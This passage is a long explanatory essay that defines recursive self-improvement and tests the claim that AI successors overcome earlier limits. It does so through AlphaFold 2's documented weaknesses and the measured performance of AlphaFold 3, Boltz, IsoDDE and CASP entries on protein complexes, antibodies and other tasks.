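# Recursive self-improvement of AI and the limits of AlphaFold 2: will successors overcome them?

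## What are recursive self-improvement and AlphaFold 2?

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which are then better at helping to build the next ones. Writers disagree about how much human involvement the term allows. AlphaFold 2 is a program that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from the order of its amino acids. DeepMind, Google's London-based AI laboratory, unveiled it in 2020, and DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and John Jumper shared in the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for the work.

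People who expect AI to keep improving often argue from its track record that successors soon overcome each model's limitations. AlphaFold 2 is a good test of that argument because scientists documented its limitations early and have since measured several generations of successors against them. In this argument, recursive self-improvement is a reason to expect successors to arrive faster and faster.

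### Proteins and their shapes

A protein is a chain of amino acids, small molecules that come in twenty common kinds. A cell links them in the order its DNA specifies. The chain then folds, and the resulting shape largely determines what the protein does. Insulin can regulate blood sugar and antibodies can fight infection because of their shapes. In CASP's *Artificial intelligence solution to a 50-year-old science challenge could ‘revolutionise’ medical research* (2020), the structural biologist John Moult warned that even tiny rearrangements of proteins can have catastrophic effects on health.

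Experimenters can determine a protein's shape by scattering X-rays off a crystal of it or by imaging frozen samples with an electron microscope. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021), the paper that describes AlphaFold 2, puts the effort at months to years for a single structure. The results go into the Protein Data Bank (PDB), a public archive that began at Brookhaven National Laboratory in 1971 (Chakraborty, Bhattacharya and Lee, *The transformative impact of AI-enabled AlphaFold 3*). According to *AlphaFold* (2020), DeepMind's announcement of AlphaFold 2, the archive held about 170,000 structures, compared with 180 million known protein sequences, or roughly one structure for every thousand sequences.

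Computation ought to be able to close that gap, because Christian Anfinsen's refolding experiment of 1961 showed that a protein's sequence encodes its folded shape, with some exceptions. The direct route is to simulate the forces between the atoms until the chain settles, but as Bouatta, Sorger and AlQuraishi (2021) note in *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2*, such simulations had folded only small proteins of ten to 80 amino acids. AlphaFold 2 instead learns from structures that experimenters have solved and from evolutionary data.

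### How AlphaFold 2 works

The user supplies one amino-acid sequence. Standard search programs add related sequences from large databases and, if any exist, a few solved structures of related proteins. AlphaFold 2 then computes a 3D position for every atom heavier than hydrogen and a confidence score for each part of the structure.

Related sequences can help show which amino acids touch in a folded protein. Versions of the same protein in different species usually keep the same shape, although many of their amino acids have changed. If two amino acids are far apart along the chain but touch once it folds, a mutation that makes one bulkier tends to spoil the fit unless the other changes too, so the two positions vary together. A multiple sequence alignment (MSA) puts the related sequences in rows, with matching positions in the same column, which makes these paired changes visible. The review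 *Starting at Go* dates the shift toward statistical methods of this kind to around 2010. Earlier systems, including the first AlphaFold, reduced the alignment to summary statistics and gave those to a neural network. AlphaFold 2 takes the raw alignment, which Bouatta and colleagues identify as one of its main departures from earlier systems.

The alignment passes through 48 processing blocks in sequence, which Jumper and colleagues named the Evoformer. Each block works on two tables. One has a row for every related sequence and a column for every position in the chain. The other has an entry for every pair of positions, which stores what the network has computed so far about where the two lie relative to each other. The blocks update both tables mainly by attention, in which learned weights determine how much each entry draws on each of the others, however far apart they are. Each block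 uses patterns in the alignment to update the pair table, and uses the pair table to adjust how it weighs the alignment.

AlphaFold 2 also keeps the pair table geometrically possible. If position A is near B, and B is near C, then A cannot be far from C. So each block updates the entry for a pair using the entries for the other two sides of the triangles that contain the pair.

A second component, the structure module, turns the tables into coordinates. It treats each amino acid as a rigid piece with a position and an orientation. All the pieces start at the same point, facing the same way, and the module moves and turns them over several rounds. At this stage nothing forces neighbours in the chain to stay joined, so every part of the protein can shift at once without dragging the rest along. Small networks compute the angles of the side chains, which are the parts that differ from one amino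 acid to another. At the end, a conventional physics program corrects any impossible bonds, but this does not make the structure more accurate.

The whole network then runs again with its own output as part of the input. Jumper and colleagues call this recycling, and by default it happens three times after the first pass. To see what the repetition achieves, they trained a separate structure module for each of the 48 blocks, which gave 192 intermediate structures per protein across the four passes. The protein LmrP reached its final shape within the first few layers. ORF8, a protein of the virus that causes COVID-19, changed structure several times and needed nearly the full depth of the network.

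AlphaFold 2 gives each amino acid a confidence score, pLDDT, from 0 to 100, which estimates how well the predicted distances around that amino acid would agree with the experimental structure. On 10,795 protein chains newer than anything in the training data, Jumper and colleagues found a correlation of 0.76 between the score and the true accuracy. The score is far from perfect, but good enough for a biologist to tell the reliable parts of a prediction from the doubtful ones.

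AlphaFold 2 was trained partly on the predictions of an earlier version of itself. DeepMind first trained a version on PDB structures released up to April 2018, then ran it on about 356,000 further sequences and kept the high-confidence predictions. It then trained the final model from scratch, drawing three-quarters of the training examples from those predictions and the rest from experimental structures. This technique, called self-distillation, considerably improved accuracy.

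### The result at CASP14

A laboratory that tests its own program on structures already in the archive can overestimate the program's accuracy, because the training data may have included the answers. Moult and Krzysztof Fidelis founded CASP (Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction) in 1994 to prevent this. Every two years, its organisers release only the sequences of proteins whose structures experimenters have just solved, or are about to solve, and have not published. Research groups generally have three weeks to submit predictions, which independent assessors compare with the experimental structures. In the 2020 round, the fourteenth, 97 groups submitted more than 67,000 predictions, according to the organisers' overview, *Critical assessment of methods of protein structure prediction (CASP)* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2021).

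The main measure is the global distance test, GDT_TS. Assessors lay the predicted chain over the real one and calculate the percentage of amino acids within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their true positions. The score is the average of the four percentages. (An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre; a carbon atom is about 1.4 ångströms wide.) Moult informally considers a score of about 90 competitive with experimental results.

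AlphaFold 2's median score was 92.4 overall and 87.0 on the hardest targets, which had no detectable relatives among known structures. Two years earlier, the first AlphaFold's medians were 68.5 overall and 58.9 on the hardest targets. In 2016, the best median on the hardest targets was about 40.

AlphaFold 2 was much more accurate than the other entrants. Jumper and colleagues report a median error in the protein's backbone of 0.96 ångströms, against 2.8 for the next best method. Their measure excludes the worst-fitting 5 per cent of each chain; DeepMind's announcement gave a typical error of about 1.6 ångströms. The official ranking, CASP's *TS Analysis*, adds up z-scores, which measure how many standard deviations a prediction lies above the average entry. AlphaFold 2 totalled 244.0 over 92 protein domains. The runner-up, BAKER, totalled 90.8, or 92.1 under a rule that penalises below-average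 predictions less. Other groups achieved a higher GDT_TS than AlphaFold 2 on only four targets.

The assessors did not know at first whose predictions these were. In *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction*, one team involved in the assessment recalls an online meeting in August 2020 at which the assessor Nick Grishin said that "either this group is close to solving the folding problem or they cheated somehow".

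Kryshtafovych and colleagues concluded that the results solve the classical protein folding problem, "at least for single proteins". That qualification matters because most proteins work with others. The problem here is predicting a protein's shape. Bouatta and colleagues liken AlphaFold 2 to a powerful new laboratory instrument that yields the finished shape without explaining how the chain folds into it.

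### What people mean by recursive self-improvement

Human researchers designed AlphaFold 2. Recursive self-improvement concerns what happens as AI systems take over some of that design work, but the vocabulary is inconsistent. In *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*, the economist Tom Cunningham (2026) collected definitions from the mathematician I. J. Good's "intelligence explosion" of 1965 to the present and found that most of the terms had one user each. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) surveyed 1,250 papers in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* and complained that words such as "self-refine" and "self-play" lump together very different ambitions.

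In its loosest sense, recursive self-improvement means any contribution by AI to the development of AI. Researchers at METR, a non-profit organisation that measures what AI systems can do, include Elon Musk and the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy among those who use the term this way. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, similarly said in the Los Angeles Times' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously* that people have for years used one generation of models to write code for the next. AlphaFold 2 would also qualify, since most of the final version's training examples were predictions from an earlier version, though humans planned and ran every step. A definition this broad cannot support a dramatic conclusion because, as *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) observes, almost any technology since the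 dawn of humanity has contributed to its own improvement.

Stricter definitions depend on who does the research. The forecaster Ajeya Cotra, whose terms Cunningham includes in his survey, uses "parity" for the point at which removing the AI systems from a field would slow it down more than removing all the humans. The strictest definition requires an AI system that designs and develops its own successor with no human involvement. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark adopt this definition in *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026 by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. They add that "we are not there yet" and that the outcome is not inevitable. Clark has elsewhere called this the "maximalist" version and distinguished it from a "prosaic" one, in which AI gives the laboratories' productivity a compounding boost. In October 2026, Sarma, Steratore and colleagues reported in *Recursive Self-Improvement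 and Automated AI Research and Development* that no disclosed system sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors.

Neither usage specifies how fast AI progresses. To describe that, Cunningham and colleagues prefer the term *self-sustaining acceleration*, which means that AI systems are enough to make progress in AI speed up, without any growth in the human workforce, computing power or other outside inputs. They define this precisely for algorithmic efficiency, A, which rises as developers need less computing power to train a model of a given ability. If Ȧ is the rate at which A increases, acceleration is self-sustaining when the growth rate Ȧ/A rises as A rises, with the outside inputs held fixed. Each doubling of efficiency would then take less time than the one before.

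Progress might not accelerate even if AI systems did all the research, because each improvement could take so much more work to find than the last that progress slowed down. Progress can also accelerate while humans still take part in the research, since the definition holds their number constant, not at zero.

*Intelligence explosion* usually means a rapid, accelerating rise in AI capability, driven mainly by AI doing AI research. Cunningham and colleagues use the term only for capabilities that go to infinity in finite time. The economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones had already distinguished two cases. In the first, growth rates rise without limit but stay finite at every date, and in the second, output becomes infinite by a definite date. Nobody expects a real machine to reach infinity, so the second case is best read as a sign that the equations will stop applying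 at some point, perhaps after a great deal of growth.

### Two claims in one argument

The statement "AI will overcome its present limits, because AI is now improving itself" contains two claims that need different evidence.

The first argument is an induction: successors have removed past limitations, so they will remove the present ones. In protein prediction, for example, CASP added a category for refining predicted structures in 2008, on the assumption that methods based on data alone would never reach atomic accuracy and that physical simulation would be needed to achieve it. AlphaFold 2 reached that accuracy directly, and no refined model in 2020 came near it. But the induction depends on which years are counted. Progress at CASP slowed in the late 2000s and early 2010s, and extrapolating from those years would have predicted very little of what followed.

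The second claim is that AI will build the successors, and do so ever faster. Judging it requires measuring how much AI contributes to AI research and how much that contribution grows with each generation.

AlphaFold 2's successors could overcome its limitations without recursive self-improvement. A human team raised AlphaFold's median score on the hardest targets by 28 points between 2018 and 2020, as part of a project that DeepMind describes as four years of work. If human teams kept improving it at a steady pace, they might overcome every limitation in turn without any acceleration.

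The mechanism could also hold without the induction. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish "narrow" capabilities, which help to optimise AI research, from "broad" ones that matter in the wider economy, and the narrow capabilities could advance rapidly without the broad ones. If AI agents became so good at improving training methods that new models arrived twice as often, a protein model would still have to learn from measurements. Bouatta and colleagues think it fortunate that the PDB covers the range of protein folds well enough to train AlphaFold 2, and doubt whether the same approach would work for other molecules, especially RNA. Where the measurements do not exist, new models might arrive quickly but all reach the same limit.

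People understandably join the claims, because if AI does speed up its own development, that would explain why the induction holds and bring its predictions nearer. But even if AlphaFold's successors overcame every limit, that would not show that AI had built any of them. In 2021, Jumper and colleagues made an inductive forecast that a future system would remove AlphaFold 2's difficulty with chains whose shape depends on contact with different proteins. Their reason, which did not depend on AI doing the research, was that the same ideas should extend readily to whole complexes.

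## What could AlphaFold 2 not do?

Jumper and colleagues trained AlphaFold 2 to produce the structure most likely to appear in the PDB for a given chain. Biologists often need to know something else, such as where a drug attaches to a protein or whether a mutation will ruin it. Between 2020 and 2022, it became clear that AlphaFold 2 was unreliable, or no use at all, for eight things:

- complexes of several different proteins
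- antibodies bound to their targets
- DNA, RNA, ions and ligands (small molecules, such as drugs, that bind to a protein)
- binding affinity, which is how strongly two molecules bind
- proteins with few known relatives
- the effects of single mutations
- proteins that take more than one shape
- disordered regions, which have no fixed shape

These limitations need different remedies. Some tasks lay outside the program's design, so a successor needed different inputs and outputs. Other tasks lacked data, which a redesign alone would not supply. For the last two items on the list, AlphaFold 2 returned one static structure although no single structure is correct. I group the limitations by their main cause, though several have more than one.

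### Tasks outside the design

AlphaFold 2 takes only a single chain of amino acids as input, so a user cannot enter a drug, a metal ion or a strand of DNA.

This matters most for chains that get their shape from their neighbours. Jumper and colleagues found that AlphaFold 2 was much weaker on chains with few internal contacts compared with their contacts with different proteins. A typical case is a domain that bridges other parts of a large complex and gets almost all of its shape from them. But the program often did well on complexes made of several copies of one chain. It correctly predicted a protein in which three copies wind around one another, although the input did not specify the number of copies.

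Jumper and colleagues explain that when a partner, ligand or ion can be predicted from a protein's sequence, AlphaFold 2 is likely to produce a structure that allows for it. One CASP14 protein binds zinc, and AlphaFold 2 placed the side chains around the zinc accurately but left out the zinc itself. It could also predict the structures of proteins that fold only around haem, the iron-containing group that carries oxygen in blood. But a gap of the right shape in a structure is not enough for a chemist to tell where a new drug would bind, or whether the protein would change shape around it.

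Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues (2023), in *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses*, tested how closely AlphaFold's predictions match experimental data. Most earlier tests compared predictions with structures in the PDB, which are crystallographers' interpretations of their data. Terwilliger and colleagues instead used 102 electron density maps, which show where the electrons in a crystal lie. They computed the maps without using the PDB structures but with help from AlphaFold predictions, so any bias should have favoured AlphaFold.

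The average correlation with the maps was 0.56 for the predictions and 0.86 for the PDB structures. Some predictions had the right details but were bent, or had whole domains out of place. When the researchers smoothly warped each prediction to correct for this, the average rose to 0.67, which closed little more than a third of the gap.

High confidence scores did not rule out large errors. Among amino acids that scored above 90, the median error was 0.6 ångströms, but about 10 per cent were more than 2 ångströms out of place. Among those that scored between 70 and 80, a third were out of place by more than 2 ångströms. These errors were greater than the normal variation that comes from proteins flexing and crystals packing in different ways. Between pairs of crystal structures of the same protein, packed differently, the median difference was only 0.3 ångströms, and 5 per cent of positions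 differed by more than 2.

An error of about 1 ångström hardly matters to someone comparing distantly related proteins, but it can mislead someone fitting a drug into a pocket. Terwilliger and colleagues found that at least 7 per cent of the predicted side chains they checked were clearly incompatible with the experimental data. The rate was the same among the 733 amino acids that the original experimenters had mentioned by name in their papers, many of them important to the protein's function.

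Terwilliger and colleagues point out that AlphaFold 2 could not be expected to reproduce details that depend on ligands, ions, chemical modifications or the protein's environment. Their comparison does not separate errors due to these factors from ordinary mistakes. Their sample was also easier than average, with 86 per cent of its amino acids scoring above 90 for confidence, compared with 36 per cent across human proteins.

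Predicting binding affinity, or how strongly molecules bind, was the task furthest from AlphaFold 2's design. None of its outputs estimates this. Adding ligands to the model would not be enough, because a PDB structure records where a molecule binds but not how strongly, and two drugs can occupy the same pocket with very different affinities. A model that predicts affinity must also be trained on separate affinity measurements.

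### Tasks short of data

Some proteins have few known relatives, which leaves AlphaFold 2 with little evolutionary data. Jumper and colleagues measured how accuracy varied with the depth of the sequence alignment, which is roughly the number of distinct related sequences that cover a typical position. They used PDB chains released after the training cut-off and excluded those with many contacts to different proteins. Accuracy fell substantially when the depth was below about 30 sequences, and extra sequences made little difference above about 100.

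They hypothesize that the network needs the alignment to find the rough shape early on, but can refine it largely without the alignment. A second experiment fits this explanation. They reran the CASP14 proteins without one or both of two large databases rich in sequences from environmental samples, such as soil and seawater. Removing either database lowered the average GDT score by less than one point, while removing both lowered it by 6.1 points. Most proteins' scores hardly changed, but a few fell by more than 20 points. The average is therefore a poor guide to the risk for a particular protein, which depends on whether its alignment stays above the threshold.

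An antibody bound to its target is a complex, so AlphaFold 2's single-chain design already ruled it out. But even a version that accepted several chains would have lacked useful evolutionary data. Paired mutations can reveal contacts between two proteins that evolved together, just as they do within one chain. An antibody and its target have no such shared history, because the immune system makes the antibody within weeks by shuffling gene segments and mutating the result. The loops that bind the target are also the parts that vary most.

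AlphaFold 2 also has trouble with single mutations. When a user changes one amino acid in the input, the related sequences in the alignment stay much the same, and the predicted structure tends to as well. Buel and Walters (2022) illustrated this in *Can AlphaFold2 predict the impact of missense mutations on structure?* with parts of three proteins: hHR23a, myosin VI and BRCA1. Experiments had shown that a mutation disrupts the structure of each. AlphaFold missed the changes, according to the summary of their work in *GTExome*. Buel and Walters attribute the failure to the training data, because no database of structure-disrupting mutations exists.

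It is debatable whether AlphaFold 2 should have predicted anything different. *Rosetta Energy Analysis of AlphaFold2 models* distinguishes mutations that distort a protein's folded shape from those that mainly change the energy needed to unfold it. With the second kind, the folded shape may stay the same even though the protein spends less time in it or never reaches it. The paper traces its disagreement with earlier work to the expectation that AlphaFold 2 should not return a folded structure for a protein that unfolds in experiments. I think this is a fair defence of the predicted shape, but a doctor still can't use that shape to determine whether a patient's protein will fold.

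The confidence score might still have revealed the damage if it dropped when a mutation made the protein less stable. Pak, Markhieva and colleagues (2023), in *Using AlphaFold to predict the impact of single mutations on protein stability*, tested this on 1,154 mutations in 73 proteins for which laboratories had measured the change in stability. The correlation between that change and the change in confidence at the mutated position was −0.17. The sign is as expected, but the correlation accounts for only about 3 per cent of the variation. Average confidence across the whole protein showed no correlation. In 796 mutants of green fluorescent protein, which glows less when a mutation damages it, the correlation between brightness and confidence at the mutated position was 0.17.

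DeepMind had never claimed that AlphaFold could predict the effects of mutations, and warned in guidance quoted by Pak and colleagues that it "has not been validated" for this. Pak and colleagues doubted that a purpose-built neural network would soon do much better, because so few measurements existed to train it. They counted about 10,000 measured changes in stability, or roughly 10 kilobytes of data, compared with 100 gigabytes of structures in the Protein Data Bank.

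Other tests were more favourable, but they measured different things. *AlphaFold2 Can Predict Single-Mutation Effects* (McBride, Polev and colleagues, 2023) ignored the confidence score and measured how far the structure shifts locally between proteins that differ by one to three mutations. Across 3,901 structures, the predicted shifts correlated with the experimental ones. *A structural biology community assessment of AlphaFold2 applications* used AlphaFold 2's structures as input to three programs that estimate the effects of mutations. On data covering 117,135 mutations in 33 proteins, these programs did at least as well with the predicted structures as with experimental ones.

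AlphaFold 2's structures therefore contain useful information about mutations, although its confidence score is a poor guide to stability. The separate programs that predict stability changes are not very accurate either. Pak and colleagues report that in independent tests, the predictions of such programs have a correlation of at most 0.59 with measured changes, even when the programs start from experimental structures.

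### Where one static structure is the wrong kind of answer

Some proteins switch between two stable folds, often in response to a change in their surroundings, so even a perfect prediction of one fold misses the other. In *AlphaFold2 fails to predict protein fold switching* (2022), Chakravarty and Porter tested the program on 93 fold-switching proteins for which experimenters had solved both structures. They compared five AlphaFold 2 models of each protein with its two known folds.

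Chakravarty and Porter found that 94 per cent of the models were closer to the favoured fold, which they defined as the one that most of a protein's models resembled. Under that definition, the share could not have fallen much below 60 per cent, so the figure is less damning than it sounds. The number of proteins for which AlphaFold 2 produced both folds is better evidence, and with default settings that was only four of the 93. Chakravarty and Porter then tried removing the templates (the solved structures of related proteins that the program can use as a guide), cutting the alignment to 32 sequences, and doing both. These runs produced both folds for four more proteins, but AlphaFold 2 failed to do so for the other 85 under every setting they tried.

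When a protein has two folds, AlphaFold 2 does not always predict the more stable one, which would be a reasonable choice if it can give only one answer. In 30 per cent of cases it missed the fold that Chakravarty and Porter classed as the ground state, usually the more stable of the two. For KaiB, a protein that helps to run the daily clock of cyanobacteria, all five models showed the less stable form.

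The lack of a second structure does not fully explain the failures. In 28 of the 93 default runs, the templates included both folds, yet AlphaFold 2 predicted a switch in only three. Chakravarty and Porter conclude that it probably searches for the single most likely shape. They point out that the PDB contains mostly proteins with one fold, and that the network tends to settle on a shape early.

Running the program many more times helped somewhat. Chakravarty, Schafer and colleagues (2023), in *AlphaFold2 has more to learn about protein energy landscapes*, generated more than 280,000 models of 93 fold switchers, some with methods designed to vary the output. The models captured about 25 per cent of the switches, even though both structures of each protein were probably in the training data. These successes may partly reflect memorization. *AlphaFold predictions of fold-switched conformations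 are driven by structure memorization* describes two proteins outside the training data whose alternative folds both AlphaFold 2 and AlphaFold 3 missed completely.

Smaller movements were less of a problem for AlphaFold 2's design. According to *Fold-switching proteins push the boundaries of conformational ensemble prediction*, Bryant and Noé retrained the AlphaFold 2 network on data that left out proteins' alternative shapes, and it still predicted 57 per cent of those shapes correctly. It failed on the fold switchers, so alternative shapes are much harder to predict for some proteins than for others.

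Disordered regions are the extreme case, because they move constantly between many shapes. Experiments often cannot resolve them, so many are missing from PDB structures. AlphaFold 2 still has to assign a position to every atom, and often draws these regions as long filaments with no physical meaning. A useful answer would be a conformational ensemble, the set of shapes a protein takes and the share of time it spends in each. The program's five models are ranked attempts at a single structure, so they do not form such an ensemble.

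AlphaFold 2's confidence score tends to be low in disordered regions, so a biologist can usually tell that the predicted structure there is unreliable. In 99 disordered regions that Chakravarty and Porter tested, the score averaged 55, and only 30 per cent of amino acids scored 70 or more. In the parts of proteins that switch folds, it averaged 80, and 74 per cent of amino acids scored 70 or more. A biologist looking at a fold-switching protein therefore sees a confident prediction, with no hint that a second structure exists.

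### The limitations as a yardstick

The table lists what a successor would have to do to overcome each limitation. The results on fold switching suggest that it would also have to succeed on molecules unlike those in its training data.

| Limitation | Main cause | Early evidence | What a successor must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complexes of different proteins | Outside the design | Jumper and colleagues: much weaker on chains shaped by other proteins | Predict how separate chains fit together |
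| Ligands, ions, DNA and RNA | Outside the design | Input and output cover amino acids only | Place these molecules and predict how the protein changes around them |
| Binding affinity | Outside the design; also short of data | No output estimates binding strength | Predict measured binding strengths |
| Antibodies bound to their targets | Short of data; also outside the design | Antibody and target share no evolutionary history | Predict where and how an unfamiliar pair binds |
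| Proteins with few known relatives | Short of data | Jumper and colleagues: accuracy falls below about 30 sequences | Stay accurate with few or no related sequences |
| Effects of single mutations | Short of data; also one static answer | Pak and colleagues: correlation of −0.17 with changes in stability | Predict measured changes in stability and shape |
| More than one shape | One static answer | Chakravarty and Porter: 85 of 93 fold switchers missed | Predict each shape and how often the protein takes it |
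| Disordered regions | One static answer | Chakravarty and Porter: average confidence of 55 | Predict the range of shapes and their shares |

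## Can its successors predict how proteins bind other molecules?

AlphaFold 2's successors now attempt all the binding tasks it could not do. Between 2021 and 2026, their developers added partner proteins, then DNA, RNA, ions and drugs, and finally estimates of how strongly a drug binds. Accuracy varies widely between tasks. The newer models usually get at least the rough arrangement of a protein complex right, but they fail on about half of antibodies and do badly on RNA that resembles no known structure. With drugs, they are most reliable when the training data contained something similar.

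| Model | Year | Developer | Main addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold-Multimer | 2021 | DeepMind | Several protein chains |
| RoseTTAFold All-Atom | 2024 | David Baker's laboratory, University of Washington | DNA, RNA, ions and ligands |
| AlphaFold 3 | 2024 | Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs | The same range, with higher accuracy |
| Chai-1 | 2024 | Chai Discovery | Optional hints from experiments |
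| Boltz-1 | 2024 | Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) | Optional choice of binding pocket |
| Boltz-2 | 2025 | MIT | Binding affinity |
| IsoDDE | 2026 | Isomorphic Labs | Search for unknown binding pockets |

Co-folding models predict a protein's structure together with that of the molecules bound to it. DeepMind at first kept AlphaFold 3's trained weights confidential, as Understanding AI's *An unlikely ally for open-source protein-folding models* recounts, and other groups soon built their own versions. Chai-1 and Boltz-1 largely follow AlphaFold 3's design, according to EMBL-EBI's *How have AlphaFold 3’s predictions been validated?*, a training page from the European institute that manages the public database of AlphaFold predictions.

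IsoDDE is harder to judge. Isomorphic Labs, a DeepMind spin-off that develops drugs, published a 27-page report on it in February 2026. But the model is proprietary, and the report offers little insight into how it works, according to Scientific American's *‘An AlphaFold 4’—scientists marvel at DeepMind drug spin-off’s exclusive new AI*. All the IsoDDE results below are the company's own.

### How AlphaFold 3 places atoms

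AlphaFold 2 built structures from rigid amino-acid pieces, so it could not represent a drug. AlphaFold 3 dropped these pieces and predicts the position of every atom directly (Abramson, Adler and colleagues, 2024, *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3*).

The user enters the sequence of each protein, DNA or RNA chain, and describes each ligand with a line of text that lists its atoms and bonds. AlphaFold 3 then builds a table of pairs, as AlphaFold 2 did. Each amino acid or nucleotide in a standard chain gets one row and one column, and so does each atom of a ligand, so the table can pair an amino acid with a single atom of a drug. Four small blocks transfer information from the sequence alignment into the table, and 48 larger ones refine the table without using the alignment again.

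A diffusion module turns the table into coordinates. Abramson and colleagues took solved structures, moved the atoms by random amounts, and trained the network to recover the true positions. Correcting small movements requires the network to learn local chemistry, such as bond lengths and angles, while correcting large ones requires it to learn how the whole complex fits together. To predict a new structure, the program places the atoms at random and then corrects their positions over many steps, using the table as a guide.

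This scheme represents each atom as a point with three coordinates, whether it belongs to a protein, a drug or a zinc ion, so it can handle nearly every type of molecule in the PDB without special rules for each. Abramson and colleagues had reason to think this would work, because they had found that removing most of the complexity of AlphaFold 2's structure module had only a modest effect on accuracy.

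AlphaFold 3 predicts different structures from different random starting points. By default, it produces 25 structures and keeps the one with the highest confidence score, though the 25 do not represent the range of shapes the molecule takes in solution.

The diffusion module also introduced errors. It draws sharp local detail even where the network is uncertain, so it can predict folded structure in a disordered region. Atoms sometimes overlap, and occasionally whole chains do. In tests on ligands, 4.4 per cent of predictions had the wrong chirality, meaning part of the molecule was a mirror image of the real one. A variant of Boltz-1 addresses overlaps and mirror images by steering each prediction towards physically possible structures.

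### Complexes of several proteins

Users partly worked around AlphaFold 2's single-chain limit almost as soon as the program became available in 2021, by making simple changes to the input. That October, DeepMind described AlphaFold-Multimer, which has a similar architecture but was trained on complexes. It confirmed the forecast Jumper and colleagues had made a few months earlier that the same ideas should extend to complexes.

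In CASP, the blind prediction contest, the share of protein complexes for which at least one group submitted a successful model rose from 31 per cent in 2020 to 90 per cent in 2022, when most groups used AlphaFold-Multimer. *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) reports these figures and counts a model as successful if it scores above 0.5 on four measures of shape and contacts.

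Those percentages are based on the best of many groups' attempts, so they overstate what one program can do. Researchers often score individual predictions with DockQ, which runs from 0 to 1. The score is the average of three terms. One is the share of real contacts that the prediction reproduces, and the other two fall as the predicted interface and the smaller partner get further from their true positions. A prediction needs a score above 0.23 to count as correct. About 0.5 indicates medium quality and 0.8 high quality.

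DeepMind reported DockQ scores for 1,058 protein–protein test cases in *Performance and structural coverage of the latest, in-development AlphaFold model* (2023), its progress report on what became AlphaFold 3. The final version of AlphaFold-Multimer scored above 0.23, the threshold for the lowest grade, in 68.9 per cent of cases, and the new model did so in 78.1 per cent. The new model still fell short of that grade in more than a fifth of cases.

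In the 2024 round, CASP16, 87 groups submitted models for 40 complexes. Zhang and colleagues found that most groups scored below 0.5 on about half of the targets. Even the leading groups predicted slightly more than half of the targets to high accuracy. The results were moderately better than in 2022, but part of the gain may have come from easier targets.

Predictions for single proteins had stopped improving for a different reason. For most of these proteins, predictions already agree with experiments about as well as experimental uncertainty allows, according to the organisers' overview, *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2025). For complexes, the best submissions had an average contact score of about 0.8 out of 1, and the organisers think the limit for complexes is probably higher.

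Biologists face two further difficulties that are largely not reflected in these scores. First, they must choose among predictions without knowing the answer. PEZYFoldings, the group that was best at ranking its own models, identified its best one for only about 60 per cent of targets. Second, they may not know how many copies of each chain a complex contains. CASP had always given participants this information, but in 2024 the organisers withheld it at first. Many groups still worked it out for about 70 per cent of targets, usually from related complexes.

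Participants also failed when they did not know about other molecules in the complex. One target was a filament of a human defensin, a small antimicrobial protein, with phosphates trapped between its units. Nobody had told the participants about the phosphates, and no group predicted the right arrangement.

### Antibodies

Antibody predictions improved later, and from a much lower base. Across 66 antibody–protein cases in DeepMind's 2023 report, the share of predictions with a DockQ above 0.23 rose from 21.2 per cent with AlphaFold-Multimer to 51.5 per cent with the new model. The limitation had eased about three years after AlphaFold 2 appeared, but nearly half of the predictions still missed that threshold.

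The gains also required far more computation than usual. For the final AlphaFold 3 results on antibodies, Abramson and colleagues ran the model with 1,000 random seeds per complex instead of five, and accuracy was still rising at 1,000. Accuracy on other kinds of complex improved little with extra seeds. Abramson and colleagues argue from the antibody results that such models can learn some of the chemistry and physics of binding without relying on shared evolutionary history.

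The failure rate was similar in independent tests. FoldBench, a 2025 benchmark by Xu and colleagues, excludes targets that closely resemble training examples. EMBL-EBI reports that AlphaFold 3 did better on FoldBench's antibodies than the other models tested, but still failed on more than half of them.

CASP16 included eight antibody or nanobody complexes. (A nanobody is a small binding fragment derived from the antibodies of llamas and their relatives.) Zhang and colleagues scored only the contacts between the antibody and its target, because contacts between an antibody's own chains are easy to predict and would have inflated the scores.

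The group kozakovvajda succeeded on more than 60 per cent of the eight targets, well ahead of every other group. It used a traditional physics-based docking program to generate many possible arrangements, then refined them with versions of AlphaFold. One success was a nanobody bound to human haemoglobin, for which 95 per cent of the submitted models scored 0.2 or less. Kryshtafovych and colleagues could not tell how much the docking program contributed and how much the extensive sampling did. Eight targets are also too few for firm conclusions, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge.

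Isomorphic Labs (2026) claims a further large gain for IsoDDE. On 334 antibody complexes unlike those in its training data, IsoDDE reportedly made 2.3 times as many high-quality predictions (using a DockQ threshold of 0.8) as AlphaFold 3 and 19.8 times as many as Boltz-2. These ratios are hard to interpret without the underlying rates, since a 2.3-fold improvement could be from 10 to 23 per cent or from 40 to 92 per cent.

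For the 2026 round, CASP17, the organisers made immune complexes a separate category. CASP (2026) called them "a major failure area for current deep learning methods" and said that the 2024 results suggested a performance plateau.

The first CASP17 results appeared at the end of November. In *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, an article for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, 毛 and 杨 (2026) report that a joint team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputing Center in Tianjin ranked first for immune complexes and for complexes overall. The team's system, EnsembleFold, runs several prediction programs in parallel and selects among their structures. The announcement came from the Tianjin centre and gives rankings but no accuracy scores, so it does not show whether the plateau has ended.

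### DNA and RNA

Since 2024, general-purpose models such as RoseTTAFold All-Atom and AlphaFold 3 have accepted DNA and RNA as input. Abramson and colleagues found that AlphaFold 3 predicted complexes of proteins with DNA or RNA more accurately than RoseTTAFold2NA, a specialised program. On ten RNA targets from CASP's 2022 round, it also beat the best AI-based entry, but not the best entry that had help from human experts.

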